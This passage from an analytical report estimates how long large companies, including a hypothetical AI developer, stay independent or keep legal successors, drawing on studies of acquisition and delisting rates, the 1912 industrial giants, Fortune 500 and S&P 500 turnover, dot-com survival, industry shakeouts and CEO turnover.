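Doidge and colleagues found that buyers acquired an average of 4.6% of listed American companies a year from 1975 to 2012. Mauboussin and Callahan found the same average for 1976 to 2022. If acquisition were the only risk and the rate stayed at that level, 62% of companies would last ten years and 24% would last thirty.

The yearly rates vary widely around the average, as these examples from Doidge and colleagues' series show.

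| Year | Acquired | Removed for cause | All departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 1988 | 5.9% | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 1991 | 2.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| 2000 | 8.6% | 4.2% | 12.9% |
| 2007 | 7.3% | 1.9% | 9.3% |
| 2009 | 2.9% | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 2012 | 4.7% | 2.3% | 7.2% |

Acquisitions come in waves that follow the stock market. They peaked in the late 1980s, around 2000 and in 2007, and fell in the slumps that followed. In 1991 and 2009, exchanges delisted more companies than buyers acquired. In a slump, a company is therefore less likely to be bought but more likely to fail, which is worse for anyone it owes.

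Takeovers come in waves, so a ten-year forecast is less certain than the long-run average suggests. Ignoring other kinds of exit, a company listed at the start of 1975 had about a 69% chance of going ten years without a takeover, compared with about 53% for one listed at the start of 1995. Neither company's managers could have known in advance what kind of decade was coming. Over thirty years, good and bad periods partly even out, so the average is a better guide to 2056 than to 2036, at least if mergers continue to follow their past pattern.

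Listed companies leave exchanges more often in the United States than in other countries, partly because they are acquired more often. From 1997 to 2012, an average of 9.5% of listed companies left American exchanges each year, compared with 4.1% across 41 other countries. Doidge and colleagues calculate that the United States would have lost 3,729 fewer listed companies over the period if acquisitions had been as rare there as in those countries. An AI developer based elsewhere might keep its independence longer, though the foreign data are less complete.

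Acquisition is most common among middle-sized companies. Doidge and colleagues sorted companies into fifths by the value of their assets and allowed for profits, growth, industry and recent listing. Companies in the middle fifth had about 1.5 times the odds of being taken over in a given year that companies in the largest fifth had. The smallest fifth had about 0.7 times the odds of the largest, perhaps because few buyers want a tiny and often unprofitable company. The odds of removal for cause fell steadily with size, and were about ten times as high for the smallest companies as for the largest.

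Size thus protects companies strongly against failure and less strongly against takeover. However, the threshold for the largest fifth is low by 2026 standards, because the size boundaries date from 1996, when the average listed company was worth about $2 billion in 2023 dollars.

### Are listed lifespans getting shorter?

*Die Another Day* (Reeves and Pueschel, 2015), from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), reported in much-simplified terms that a listed American company had a 32% chance of disappearing within five years, up from 5% half a century earlier. The study covered about 35,000 companies and found the rise in every sector and among companies of all sizes and ages. Reeves and Pueschel describe all these exits as "failing", even mergers, on the grounds that a company that goes public usually means to succeed on its own.

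Reeves and Pueschel explain the rise as a succession, like that of plants in a forest. Many small, young companies listed in the 1980s and 1990s, and those that survived drove out established companies. Established companies in turn began buying smaller rivals. Their example is Compaq, a computer maker founded in 1982. It bought the much older and larger DEC in 1998, and HP bought Compaq after the dot-com collapse. Someone who held a promise from DEC in 1997 would have depended on Compaq to keep it a year later, and then on HP.

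The comparison with the 1960s is unreliable because the low death rate in those years mostly reflects deaths missing from the data. BCG also used Compustat, which recorded no exits in its first 15 years, according to a note to the article. The 5% baseline comes from just after that period, when Daepp and colleagues still found very few exits.

CRSP's yearly rates allow a fairer comparison from 1975 onwards. Compounding them gives a five-year exit risk of about 22% for 1975–79, 48% for 1997–2001 and 34% for 2008–12. BCG's 32% was therefore about right for its time, but the risk had risen by about half since the 1970s rather than sixfold, and by 2012 it was well below its peak.

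Reeves and Pueschel also reported that the average age at which companies died had nearly halved in three decades. That average can fall even if no company faces a greater risk of dying. When thousands of new companies list within a few years, more of the companies that die will be young because more of the listed companies are young.

Their stronger objection is to Daepp and colleagues' method, because pooling sixty years of data can hide changes over time. Even if the hazard doesn't depend on a company's age, it can double from one decade to the next, and CRSP's figures show something like this. The 0.058 estimate is an average over good and bad periods, and the hazard during the period a promise covers may be quite different.

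Later evidence shows that survival fell and then recovered. Doidge and colleagues found that 63% of companies that listed between 1975 and 1996 were still listed five years later, compared with 51% of those that listed between 1997 and 2000 and 65% of those that listed between 2001 and 2007. Mauboussin and Callahan extended the comparison to the 2010s with data from the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder. They found that five-year and seven-year survival declined from the 1970s to the 1990s, then rebounded over the next two decades. They think the mix of listed companies explains this better than any change in the pace of innovation.

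The mix of listed companies changed a great deal. *Are there Too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) finds that the average listed company was worth $11.35 billion in 2023, more than five times as much as in 1996 after inflation. The average age of listed companies rose from 11 years to about 20 by 2019. Larger and older companies rarely break an exchange's rules, and in some years of the 2010s fewer than 6% of listed companies left the exchanges, less than half the peak rate.

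The number of listed companies has also fallen, from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,315 in 2023, according to *The listing gap* (Stulz, 2026). A shortage of new listings explains more than half of the shortfall that Doidge and colleagues measured against other countries up to 2012, so the decline is weaker evidence of shorter company lives than some commentators assume. Stulz estimates that a company with at least 1,000 employees has about a 50% chance of being listed, down from more than 80% fifty years ago. Records of listed companies therefore cover a smaller share of companies than they used to, and they omit the years an AI developer spends as a private company.

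*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers 29,754 shares listed between 1926 and 2025. Morningstar reports that they were listed for 11.7 years on average, with a median of 6.8 years. The median is well below a half-life of ten to twelve years, but for shares still trading when the data ended, it counts only the years up to that point. It also combines a century of data, so it can't show whether lifespans are shrinking.

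The recovery may not last. Removals for cause jumped in 2022 and 2023 because many companies that had listed in the boom of 2020 and 2021 performed badly. Some had gone public by merging with special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money on the stock market to merge with a private business they have yet to find. By 2023 exchanges were again removing more companies than buyers were acquiring.

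Earlier booms ended in a similar way. Mauboussin and Callahan cite research in which 41% of companies that listed in a "hot" market, with many new issues and eager buyers, had delisted within five years, compared with 30% of those that listed in a "cold" one. Mergers accounted for 60% of the hot-market departures and 70% of the cold-market ones, so about 16% of hot-market companies and 9% of cold-market companies left for other reasons, usually bad ones. A developer that lists during a boom in AI shares belongs in the hot-market group, though few companies in that group were nearly as large.

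## The world's largest companies since 1912

Very large companies can survive losses that would ruin a small one, and few buyers can afford them. The economic historian Leslie Hannah examined how much these advantages help companies last in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"* (1999), which follows the 100 largest industrial companies of 1912 until 1995. The title refers to the economist Alfred Marshall, who in 1890 compared firms to trees in a forest, which grow and then decay. By 1910 he was less sure, because big joint-stock companies often stagnated but did not readily die.

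### The giants of 1912

The list covers mining and manufacturing companies worldwide that were worth at least $26 million in 1912. A typical one had more than 10,000 employees, and the largest, US Steel, had 221,025. Just over half were American, and most of the others were British or German. Hannah chose the companies by their value in 1912, so the list includes some that few people remember today, such as Central Leather and Hohenlohe.

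By 1995, 52 of the 100 were still independent and 21 were still among the world's 100 largest industrial companies. Only 28 were both independent and larger than in 1912, after allowing for the general rise in American share prices. An appendix to the Spanish version of the study, *La evolución de las grandes empresas en el siglo XX* (Hannah, 1996), gives the fate of each company. Other companies had bought 39 of the 48 that had not stayed independent, and governments had nationalised six (three in Russia in 1917 and three French coal companies in 1945). Two had gone into liquidation, and one, the British arms maker Armstrong Whitworth, had gone bankrupt.

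Outright failure was therefore rare, though serious trouble was more common. Hannah counts 29 companies that went through some form of liquidation, nationalisation or bankruptcy. Some recovered. Texaco, for example, declared bankruptcy in 1987 but was about five times its 1912 size in 1995. The count of independent companies is a little high, because it apparently includes Singer and US Rubber, whose remnants Hannah valued at zero.

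The table converts these totals into yearly hazards, on the assumption that each hazard stayed constant for 83 years.

| Event | Companies affected by 1995 | Hazard per year | Unaffected after 10 years | Unaffected after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the top 100 | 79 | 1.9% | 83% | 57% |
| Lost independence | 48 | 0.8% | 92% | 79% |
| Liquidation, nationalisation or bankruptcy, even if temporary | 29 | 0.4% | 96% | 88% |

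At 0.8% a year, half of the companies would lose their independence in about 88 years, compared with ten to twelve years for ordinary listed companies. In the German version, *Die Überlebenschancen der Großen* (1998), Hannah nevertheless calls the large companies' advantage surprisingly small, given how much larger they were. That is a fair comment on the economics of size, but the advantage matters a great deal to anyone waiting thirty years for a payment, because an ordinary listed company has less than a 20% chance of still being independent by then.

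### Takeovers came late

The constant rate is an average over periods that differed widely. According to the dates in Hannah's appendix, 13 of the 100 companies lost their independence by the end of 1942 and five more by the end of 1962. Buyers then acquired 30 of the remaining 82 by the end of 1992. The hazard was about 0.5% a year in the first period, 0.3% in the second and 1.5% in the third. Among small businesses the hazard falls with age, but among these large companies it was three times as high in the last period as in the first.

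Part of the reason is that takeovers became easier. Hostile bids, in which a buyer bypasses the managers and appeals directly to shareholders, were rare before the 1950s. Many of the 1912 giants had also shrunk enough for others to afford them. The companies that disappeared had, on average, fallen to 60% of their 1912 value, adjusted for share prices, by the time they did. Pullman, which made railway carriages, was the world's fourth-largest industrial company in 1912 and was worth a tenth of its former value when a buyer took it over in 1980. The economist John Kay, in *Never has the cult of gigantism gone so far*, describes this as normal for great corporations, which rarely go bust but tend to end up with a more vigorous owner after a long decline.

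Hannah also reports that a quarter of the companies had disappeared by 1945, although the appendix shows only 16 gone by then. The difference probably comes from mergers that were later undone, which the 1995 count ignores. Bayer counts as a survivor, although it merged into the chemical combine IG Farben in 1925 and became independent again only after the Allies broke up IG Farben at the end of the Second World War. A Bayer creditor whose payment fell due in 1930 had to seek it from IG Farben. A company that was independent in both 1912 and 1995 may therefore not have been independent when a payment fell due.

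Most of the best performers were in oil, chemicals and electrical equipment, where the average company more than doubled in value. Coal companies lost most of their value. But results varied about as much within industries as between them. For example, Siemens more than tripled in value, while its German rival AEG lost 70% and ended up as part of Daimler-Benz. Hannah found no rule that would have identified the survivors in advance. Of the American companies, 48% stayed independent, compared with 57% of the German and 60% of the British ones, a small difference for groups of this size.

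Hannah also observes that governments are more inclined to take over large companies than small ones. At some point they nationalised all the Russian and French companies on the list, many of the German ones and parts of several British ones. The consequences for creditors varied widely. BP and the French glassmaker Saint-Gobain went on operating much like private companies and later returned to private ownership. The Russian state expropriated the oil company Nobel Brothers, and its remaining assets in the West were worth very little when they were finally sold.

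These giants were also well established by 1912, having been joint-stock companies for an average of 32 years. Investors regarded them as safe because they had long paid generous dividends. Many others had already collapsed or shrunk after the merger and stock-market boom around 1900. Hannah expects that a list drawn up in 1900 would have shown more failures and a faster decline.

### The Fortune 500 since 1955

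*Fortune* magazine has ranked the 500 largest American companies by revenue every year since 1955. In 2015, 57 companies had appeared on every list (Huddleston 2015, *These companies have made every Fortune 500 list for 61 years*). By 2024 the number had fallen to 49, according to Fortune's *Meet the Class of 1955* (2024). *What is a Fortune 500 company?* (Rogelberg 2026) gives the 2026 number only as below 50.

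A fall from 500 to 49 in 69 years implies a hazard of 3.4% a year, about four times the rate at which Hannah's companies lost their independence. The companies that remained in 2015 have since dropped out at 1.7% a year, about half the earlier rate.

Many of these departures have little to do with survival. Until 1994 the list covered only industrial companies, mainly manufacturers and mining firms. *Fortune* then added retailers, banks and other service companies, which pushed smaller manufacturers off the list even if their sales were growing. A company also drops out if it moves its legal home abroad. Chrysler, sixth on the first list, cannot qualify because it now belongs to Stellantis, which is based in the Netherlands.

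The companies that stayed on the list are not always the same companies that made the promises, either. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies in 1955 and now share one place. General Electric has sold or spun off so much that it mostly makes jet engines, and DuPont, which has also been on the list every year, split into three in 2019. A split usually raises a question that a merger doesn't, which is who must keep the old company's promises. The lawyers who draw up the separation normally decide this, and they would have little reason to mention a pledge that nobody can enforce. *Fortune*'s own totals show how uncertain corporate identity can be. Bove (2022), in *These 49 companies have been on the Fortune 500 every year*, says that over 2,200 companies had been on the list, while Rogelberg's figure four years later is more than 1,800.

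In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) searched for the 388 largest industrial companies of 1955 on the 2018 list, which covered the top 1,000 companies in all sectors. Of the 388, 21% were still on that list as independent companies. Another 21% belonged to acquirers on the list, and foreign companies had bought a further 22%.

The remaining 36% could include companies too small for the list, companies bought by smaller American firms, and companies that failed. Companies in the original group lost their independence at a rate of 0.9% a year if all of this 36% were still independent, and 2.5% a year if none were. At those rates, between 48% and 77% of such companies would still be independent after thirty years. The upper figure is close to Hannah's but almost certainly too high, because some of the 36% must have failed or been bought.

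Ma and colleagues warn that counting an acquired company as a survivor can overstate its strength. US Steel, for example, bought National Steel in a bankruptcy sale. The buyer in such a sale can leave most of the seller's debts behind, so a company sold this way may fail the successor test as well as the independence test.

Retailers were less likely to stay at the top. Only nine of the 50 largest retailers and wholesalers of the mid-1950s were still among the 50 largest in 2018, and companies in the 2018 group had bought another 14. Ma and colleagues suggest that manufacturers gain more from experience and that successful shops are easier to imitate.

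They found that the median age of the largest industrial companies rose from 30 in 1917 to 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018, because companies founded between 1880 and 1920 predominated on all three lists. But only 50 of the 137 companies from that generation on the 2018 list had been among the 388 largest in 1955. The others reached the top later, often after decades as smaller firms. So even if AI produces a similarly durable generation of companies, the leaders of 2026 may not be the ones that last.

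*Steady change* (Louçã and Mendonça, 2002) followed the 200 largest American manufacturers through the twentieth century. Ma and colleagues cite it as one of several studies that also found constant turnover among the largest companies.

### The supposed collapse of S&P 500 lifespans

The average time that companies stay in the S&P 500, an index of large companies listed in the United States, fell from 61 years in 1958 to 25 in 1980 and 18 in 2012, according to a 2012 briefing by Richard Foster for the consultancy Innosight. Foster had made a similar argument with Sarah Kaplan in their 2001 book *Creative Destruction*. Others repeated these figures as the average lifespan of a company, which led to the popular statistic that it fell from 61 years to less than 20. They also repeated Foster's forecast that three-quarters of the index would be replaced by 2027 as a forecast that those companies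 would disappear.

The 61-year average for 1958 must be a projection from the rate at which companies were leaving the index, because Standard & Poor's published its first, smaller index in 1923 and began the 500-company version only in 1957. If about eight of 500 companies leave each year, the average stay is 61 years, and if about 28 leave, it is 18 years. A few years with unusually many or few departures can change such a projection considerably. In a 2018 report, Innosight put average tenure at 33 years in 1964 and 24 years in 2016, which is a much slower decline.

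US Steel shows that a company can leave a stock index without changing owner or ceasing to exist. To keep its 1912 value relative to the stock market, it would have had to be worth $90.5 billion in 1995. Its successor, USX, was worth only $8.7 billion that year, even after merging with a large oil company, and had fallen out of the world's top 100. Standard & Poor's moved US Steel from the S&P 500 to an index of medium-sized companies in 2014. The company stayed independent until Nippon Steel of Japan bought it in 2025, and it still exists as a subsidiary. It therefore lasted until 2014 by index membership and until 2025 by the independence test, and it still survives by the successor test.

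Companies sometimes leave the index without shrinking. In 2002 Standard & Poor's removed seven foreign companies from the index because it wanted only American ones. They included Royal Dutch, one of the two parent companies of the oil group Shell, and the Dutch parent of the consumer goods company Unilever. Both groups descend from companies on Hannah's list and are among its greatest successes. Shell was the most valuable industrial company in the world in 1995.

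Foster's figures do support the narrower claim that large companies often lose their rank, as 79 of Hannah's 100 did. This matters to investors who expect today's leaders to dominate in thirty years. It also matters to someone holding a promise, because a shrinking company has less money to spare and is easier to buy. But the decline can take decades, and the company that made the promise usually still exists during it. The index's turnover rate of 5.6% a year is therefore a poor guide to how many former members can still pay what they owe.

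### A thirty-year hazard for a very large company

An estimate that about 1.5% of very large companies lose their independence each year seems reasonable. Hannah's long-run average of 0.8% is probably too low for the present, because it includes five decades in which takeovers of giants were rare. The rate after 1962 was 1.5%, which is also within the range of 0.9% to 2.5% for the industrial companies of 1955. At 1.5%, a very large company has an 86% chance of still being independent after ten years and a 64% chance after thirty. The wider range gives a thirty-year chance of 48% to 77%.

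The chance of a legal successor is higher. Hannah's broad measure, which counts liquidation, nationalisation and bankruptcy, gives a risk of 0.4% a year, so 88% of companies would go thirty years without such an event. The risk of leaving no successor may be lower, since some of the affected companies recovered, but the measure could also miss companies that failed later under a new owner. 88% is therefore a sensible working figure.

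A large AI developer is as large as these companies but lacks their long record of profits and dividends. It is more like the giant companies of 1900, which had not yet gone through the shake-out that followed the boom. The 64% and 88% are therefore closer to upper limits for such a company than to central estimates, at least until it has survived a serious slump.

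## Technology start-ups and the dot-com companies

Technology companies have a reputation for failing early, largely because of the internet companies of the late 1990s. The index of the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most of them listed, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. This doesn't show how many companies closed, because a company can lose nearly all its market value and keep operating.

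### Internet start-ups

*Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) counts how many dot-com companies closed. It starts with 1,142 companies that sent business plans between 1998 and 2002 to a single venture capital fund, which invests in young private companies. It keeps the 788 that relied on the internet for revenue, had launched a product and had complete records. Only 14% of these ever raised venture capital, so the sample isn't skewed towards successful companies.

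A company counted as alive in 2004 if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service described in the plan. When a website had vanished, the researchers used the Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, to confirm and date the closure. If a site was still online but nobody had changed it for years, they counted the company as dead from the last update. They also counted 63 companies as dead whose owners had blocked access to both the current and the archived site. These choices probably make survival look slightly worse than it was.

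Even so, 48% of the companies were still in business in 2004. The yearly exit rate averaged 14%, and about 53% of the companies lasted five years, compared with roughly half of ordinary American businesses.

The 48% survival figure comes closest to the successor test because it includes 57 companies that had been through an acquisition. Without them, about 41% were still independent. The 48% also excludes 205 internet companies that never launched anything, and counting those as failures lowers it to 38%. The 38% figure is the most relevant to a promise from a founder with a business plan and no product.

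Raising more money did not measurably help a company survive. Goldfarb and colleagues connect this with a popular strategy of the time, "Get Big Fast", in which a company spent heavily to win customers before its rivals could. Investors presumably tried to fund the better companies, so funded companies should have lasted longer even if the money itself did nothing. The researchers caution that they could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of investors' choices.

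Luo and Mann (2011), in *Survival and growth of Silicon Valley high-tech businesses born in 2000*, followed about 2,600 firms using employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Only 17.1% were still in business at the end of 2009, compared with 28% of a typical group of Silicon Valley technology firms at the same age. These rates imply hazards of about 20% and 14% a year. Most of the gap came from two recessions, since the typical group's survival rate falls to 18.7% when adjusted to include them. Firms that started with at least 50 employees did better, but only 29% of them survived to 2009.

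Luo and Mann excluded firms that merged or sold themselves, so nearly all these exits should be closures. They also cite research finding nine-year survival rates of 19% to 26% in other industries, which would make the 2000 group only slightly worse than average. Nationally, 41% of new technology-based firms survived their fifth year, six percentage points below the rate for the whole economy, according to *How Technology-Based Start-Ups Support U.S. Economic Growth* (2017), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF. Technology start-ups seem to close somewhat faster than other new firms, but the difference is much smaller than their reputation suggests.

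### Internet companies on the stock market

Most of the dot-com companies that went public merged or were delisted within a few years. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* (Cockburn and Wagner, 2007) followed 356 internet and software companies that listed on Nasdaq between February 1998 and August 2001. By March 2005, 36.8% were still trading, 38.2% had merged with another company, and 25.0% had been delisted because the business had failed or its share price had stayed below a dollar. On average, the mergers came after 2.1 years and the delistings after 2.4.

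If the companies still trading had been listed for about five and a half years on average, these figures imply that companies stopped trading at a rate of about 18% a year, 11 points from mergers and 7 from failures. Both rates were roughly three times as high as among Loderer and Waelchli's more established companies.

A second study, *What Determines the Survival of Internet IPOs?* (Botman, van der Goot and van Giersbergen, 2004), found more failures in less time. It examined 326 Nasdaq listings from December 1996 to February 2001, many of which were probably in the other sample too. By April 2003, 37.1% were still listed, 28.8% had sold themselves or gone private, and 34.1% had delisted for negative reasons. Similar rough arithmetic gives a total hazard of about 25% a year, of which failures account for 14 percentage points. The study excluded most ordinary software companies, which were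 safer, and counted a move to a less demanding exchange as a failure. Demers and Joos's data imply that about half of the internet companies in their sample failed within five years, which is also a rate of about 14% a year.

Companies that listed later tended to fail more often. In Botman and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 30 companies (23%) that listed before 1999 had failed by April 2003, compared with 35% of those that listed in 1999 and 36% of those that listed in 2000, even though the later ones had had less time to fail. Nasdaq had relaxed its entry rules in 1997. *The Survival and Success of Penny Stock IPOs* (Carpentier and Suret, 2008) cites research showing that the new rules let in many young, speculative companies with weak finances.

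Nine of the 15 companies that ran internet networks failed, compared with only three of the 22 that made network equipment. Network operators had to pay for cables and data centres before they had enough customers. This probably explains some of the difference, although the groups are small.

The mergers were much less harmful than the failures for someone holding a promise. Cockburn and Wagner found that in their last five quarters, companies that merged had fairly stable sales and improving operating results, while those that were delisted had falling sales and were quickly running out of cash. Most of the merged companies were therefore businesses that somebody wanted to keep running.

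### Shakeouts in new industries

The dot-com crash resembles earlier episodes in which hundreds of companies entered a new industry and only a few remained a generation later. Economists call this collapse in the number of companies a shakeout. *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) compares the American shakeouts in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. Personal computers followed a similar path, with the number of firms peaking at 286 in 1987, according to The Open University's *Live fast, die young*.

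The car industry has the most detailed history. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper, 2001) traces all 725 companies that sold cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966. The number in business at one time peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 in 1941. Car sales grew strongly for most of that time, so demand did not cause the fall. By the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80% of the industry's cars.

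Klepper's explanation is that research pays better for a large company than for a small one. Suppose a new machine costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 a car. A company that makes 200,000 cars a year saves $2 million and comes out ahead in the first year, while one that makes 50,000 saves only $500,000. In the model, spending r on research lowers a company's cost per car by

a × g(r)

where a measures how good the company is at research and g(r) rises ever more slowly as spending increases. The total saving is this amount multiplied by the number of cars the company makes. Large companies therefore do more research, earn more on each car and expand faster. Their expansion pushes the price down until newcomers can no longer enter at a profit. After that, the smallest and least capable companies leave one by one. This happens even though the model lets every company copy its rivals' improvements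 for free after one period, because the large companies will already have moved on to the next improvement.

Early entrants have had longer to grow, so the model predicts that they will last longer. In the car data, companies that entered before 1905, between 1905 and 1909, and from 1910 onwards disappeared at about the same rate until they were roughly seven years old. After that, the earliest group had the best survival rate and the latest group the worst, as predicted. Companies that came from related industries such as carriage-making, or whose founders had run such firms or worked for a carmaker, also outlasted those without that background.

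Entering early did not guarantee survival. Of the 219 companies that had entered by 1904, all but a few had left the industry by 1941. Only about 6% of all the carmakers left by merging with or selling to another car company. Some of the rest stopped making cars but carried on with an older business, so the exit rate overstates how many companies went out of business.

In the tyre industry, the companies that entered just before the shakeout did worst. *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, by Buenstorf and Klepper, counts 278 American tyre producers at the peak in 1922, 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950. Those that entered before 1917 lasted 13 years on average. The 249 that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted seven years on average, and more than half were gone within five.

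Economists disagree about what set off the tyre shakeout. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, attribute it to the Banbury mixer, a machine introduced in 1916 that blended rubber with chemicals and favoured larger factories. Buenstorf and Klepper emphasise the cord tyre, a more durable design that went from 10% of sales in 1917 to nearly the whole market in 1925. They think it attracted newcomers at first but later strengthened the leading companies, which could spread the cost of improving it over more sales. In both accounts, a company's chance of surviving depended on whether it was already large when conditions changed.

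Goldfarb and colleagues put the yearly exit rates of these industries beside those of the internet start-ups.

| Industry | Early years | Sharpest shakeout | Later or wider period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 15% (1900–09) | 21% (1910–11) | 18% (1910–19) |
| Tyres | 10% (1905–20) | 30% (1921) | 19% (1922–31) |
| Televisions | – | – | 15% (1950–52) |
| Penicillin | 5.6% (1943–54) | – | 6.1% (1955–78) |
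| Internet start-ups | – | – | 14% (2000–04) |

Penicillin producers were much less likely to exit than the rest, while internet companies exited at about the same rate as makers of cars and televisions. The comparison is rough because the internet study counts acquired companies as survivors. It also includes no companies that started after the crash, which tends to raise the measured exit rate. According to the study, the internet shakeout was unusual mainly because it came so early in the industry's life.

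### How venture-backed companies end

Investors in a start-up usually get their money back when it lists on the stock market or is sold to another company. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, listings greatly outnumbered sales. *The Great Startup Sellout and the Rise of Oligopoly* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2023) uses data from the venture capital industry's trade association to show that just over 100 American venture-backed companies listed in 2019, while more than 900 were acquired. The number of venture-backed start-ups had grown sharply in the meantime, so a shortage of start-ups does not explain the decline in listings.

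Figures on acquisitions and listings leave out the companies that closed. A study on the website of CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, found that 4% of the American venture-backed companies that exited between August 2002 and early 2020 listed and 61% were sold. The other 36% did neither, and most of them presumably closed. The study includes an argument against bills that would have restricted acquisitions by large technology companies, so its sponsor had an interest in showing how much start-ups depend on selling.

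The same study reports that 42% of the acquisitions lost money for investors. About a quarter of all the exits were therefore sales at a loss, and only 35% were sales at break-even or better. A sale at a loss is more worrying for anyone the company owes, because the buyer may want the software or the staff without the obligations. These percentages describe companies that have already exited, and converting them into a yearly hazard would require knowing how many others were still private.

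Giot and Schwienbacher, in *IPOs, trade sales and liquidations*, analysed 6,000 venture-backed companies and found that internet companies were among the fastest to list and the fastest to go into liquidation. Biotechnology companies listed just as quickly but were the slowest to liquidate.

Since then, staying private has become easier. *No Exit* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes two practices that reduce the pressure to go public or sell. Start-ups let ordinary employees sell some of their shares while the company stays private, and "continuation funds" let venture investors keep their stakes beyond the normal life of a fund. Both delay a change of control, but they don't make the business more likely to succeed.

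### Why the long-run figures show little difference

Daepp and colleagues found that listed companies had a similar half-life in every sector, about ten to twelve years. The hazards of 18% to 25% among internet companies could have little effect on that result because it averages over sixty years. The data contain roughly 340,000 company-years, of which the companies in Cockburn and Wagner's sample contributed only about 1,200. If technology accounted for a tenth of the total, adding those 1,200 years at 18% to a sector that otherwise had the average hazard would shorten its half-life by less than a year.

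Shakeouts also hit different sectors at different times. Cars and tyres were the technology industries of their day, and their worst years came decades before Daepp and colleagues' data begin. By 1950, the carmakers and tyre companies on the stock market were mostly the survivors. Most sectors have had a high hazard when young and a lower one when mature, and a sector's hazard over several decades combines the two.

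Internet companies were also much younger than other companies when they listed, averaging five years old in Demers and Joos' sample, compared with nine for other technology companies and 18 for non-technology ones. Among Cockburn and Wagner's companies, the older software firms had the highest survival rate, with 53% still trading in 2005, compared with 30% of the internet service companies. A company's age and the conditions in which it listed therefore seem to explain more of the difference in survival than its sector does.

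Daepp and colleagues count both takeovers and bankruptcies as the end of a company. Two sectors with the same half-life can therefore leave very different numbers of legal successors if companies in one are mostly bought and companies in the other mostly fail.

### Hazard rates by stage

A technology company's hazard should therefore depend mainly on its stage. The table gives a range for each, as a chance per year.

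| Stage | Failure | Failure or takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 13–20% | 16–23% |
| Newly listed, ordinary conditions | 3.5–5% | 7–9% |
| Newly listed in a boom that ends in a crash | 7–14% | 18–25% |
| Dominant | about 0.5% | 1–2.5% |

The start-up range runs from Goldfarb and colleagues' five-year survival rate to the rate for Luo and Mann's firms of 2000. The second column adds about three percentage points for takeovers, based on the 57 acquisitions among the dot-coms. Venture-backed start-ups probably sell themselves more often and close less often than this.

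The failure rates for newly listed companies in ordinary conditions come from Demers and Joos's data on technology companies. The total is an estimate from Doidge and colleagues' data on young listings of all kinds, because there is no equally good series for technology alone. The boom row comes from the two studies of internet listings. Both rows apply for about five years.

The range for dominant technology companies is close to that for the twentieth century's industrial giants. A new invention can make a technology leader's products obsolete, which would justify a higher rate, but inventions can also strengthen leaders, as the cord tyre did for the leading tyre companies. Ederer and Pellegrino find that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft sold products with unusually few close substitutes in 2019. All but Microsoft had become more insulated from competition over the previous two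 decades. But this evidence is about competition rather than survival, and these companies had already succeeded when the researchers chose them.

The newly listed rows fit a private company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars in revenue better than the start-up row does, even if the company has never listed. Its size is a reason to choose the lower end of the range in whichever of those rows applies. At a hazard of 9% a year, 64% of companies would still be independent after five years. If the hazard for those survivors then fell to 1.5% because they had become dominant, 69% of them would remain independent for another 25 years. Nearly twice as many companies would therefore lose their independence in their first five years on the stock market as in the next 25. This assumes that every survivor becomes dominant, which very few carmakers did.

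## Chief executives of large listed companies

A company that stays independent for thirty years will usually have several chief executives in that time. Anyone still waiting for the company to keep a promise then depends on people who didn't make it. How much weight the leader test deserves depends on how often chief executives are replaced and how much a successor changes the company.

### Current turnover

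*2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions*, a report by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart, counts 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010, for a turnover rate of 11.2%. The S&P 1500 is a group of large, medium-sized and small companies that make up about 90% of the value of the American stock market. The turnover rate differed little by company size, at 11.8% among the large companies of the S&P 500 (59 changes), 9.8% among medium-sized companies and 11.7% among small ones.

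The 2025 figure may rise, because first counts tend to be low. Spencer Stuart's *2024 CEO Transitions* reported 147 transitions for 2024, and the firm has since raised that to 157.

Spencer Stuart counted 18 chief executive changes in technology, media and telecommunications in 2024 and 33 in 2025, or 14% of the sector's companies. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, a report from the rival search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, shows technology departures falling from 40 to 20 over the same period. That report covers 13 stock indices around the world, so the two firms are mostly counting different companies, and numbers this small vary a lot from year to year. Spencer Stuart's average rate for the sector over the two years is about 11%, the same as for companies in other sectors.

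Across those 13 indices, 234 chief executives left in 2025, the most since Russell Reynolds began counting in 2018. *Global CEO Turnover Index*, by O'Kelley and Combe, reports 101 departures in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total in nine years. In the S&P 500, first-half departures fell from 36 to 30. If the second half of 2026 resembles the second half of 2025, about 53 S&P 500 chief executives will leave during the year, or 10.6%.

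Two other counts for 2025 give similar rates. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies* covers more than 3,600 companies in 49 countries. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) projects a full-year rate from announcements up to early October.

| Source | Companies | Changes in 2025 | Yearly rate | Average years served by those who left |
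|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart | S&P 1500 | 168 | 11.2% | 8.5 |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | – | 13% | 9 |
| The Conference Board | Russell 3000 | – | 11% | 8 |
| Korn Ferry | Worldwide | 411 | 11% | 5.9 |
| Russell Reynolds | 13 indices worldwide | 234 | – | 7.1 |

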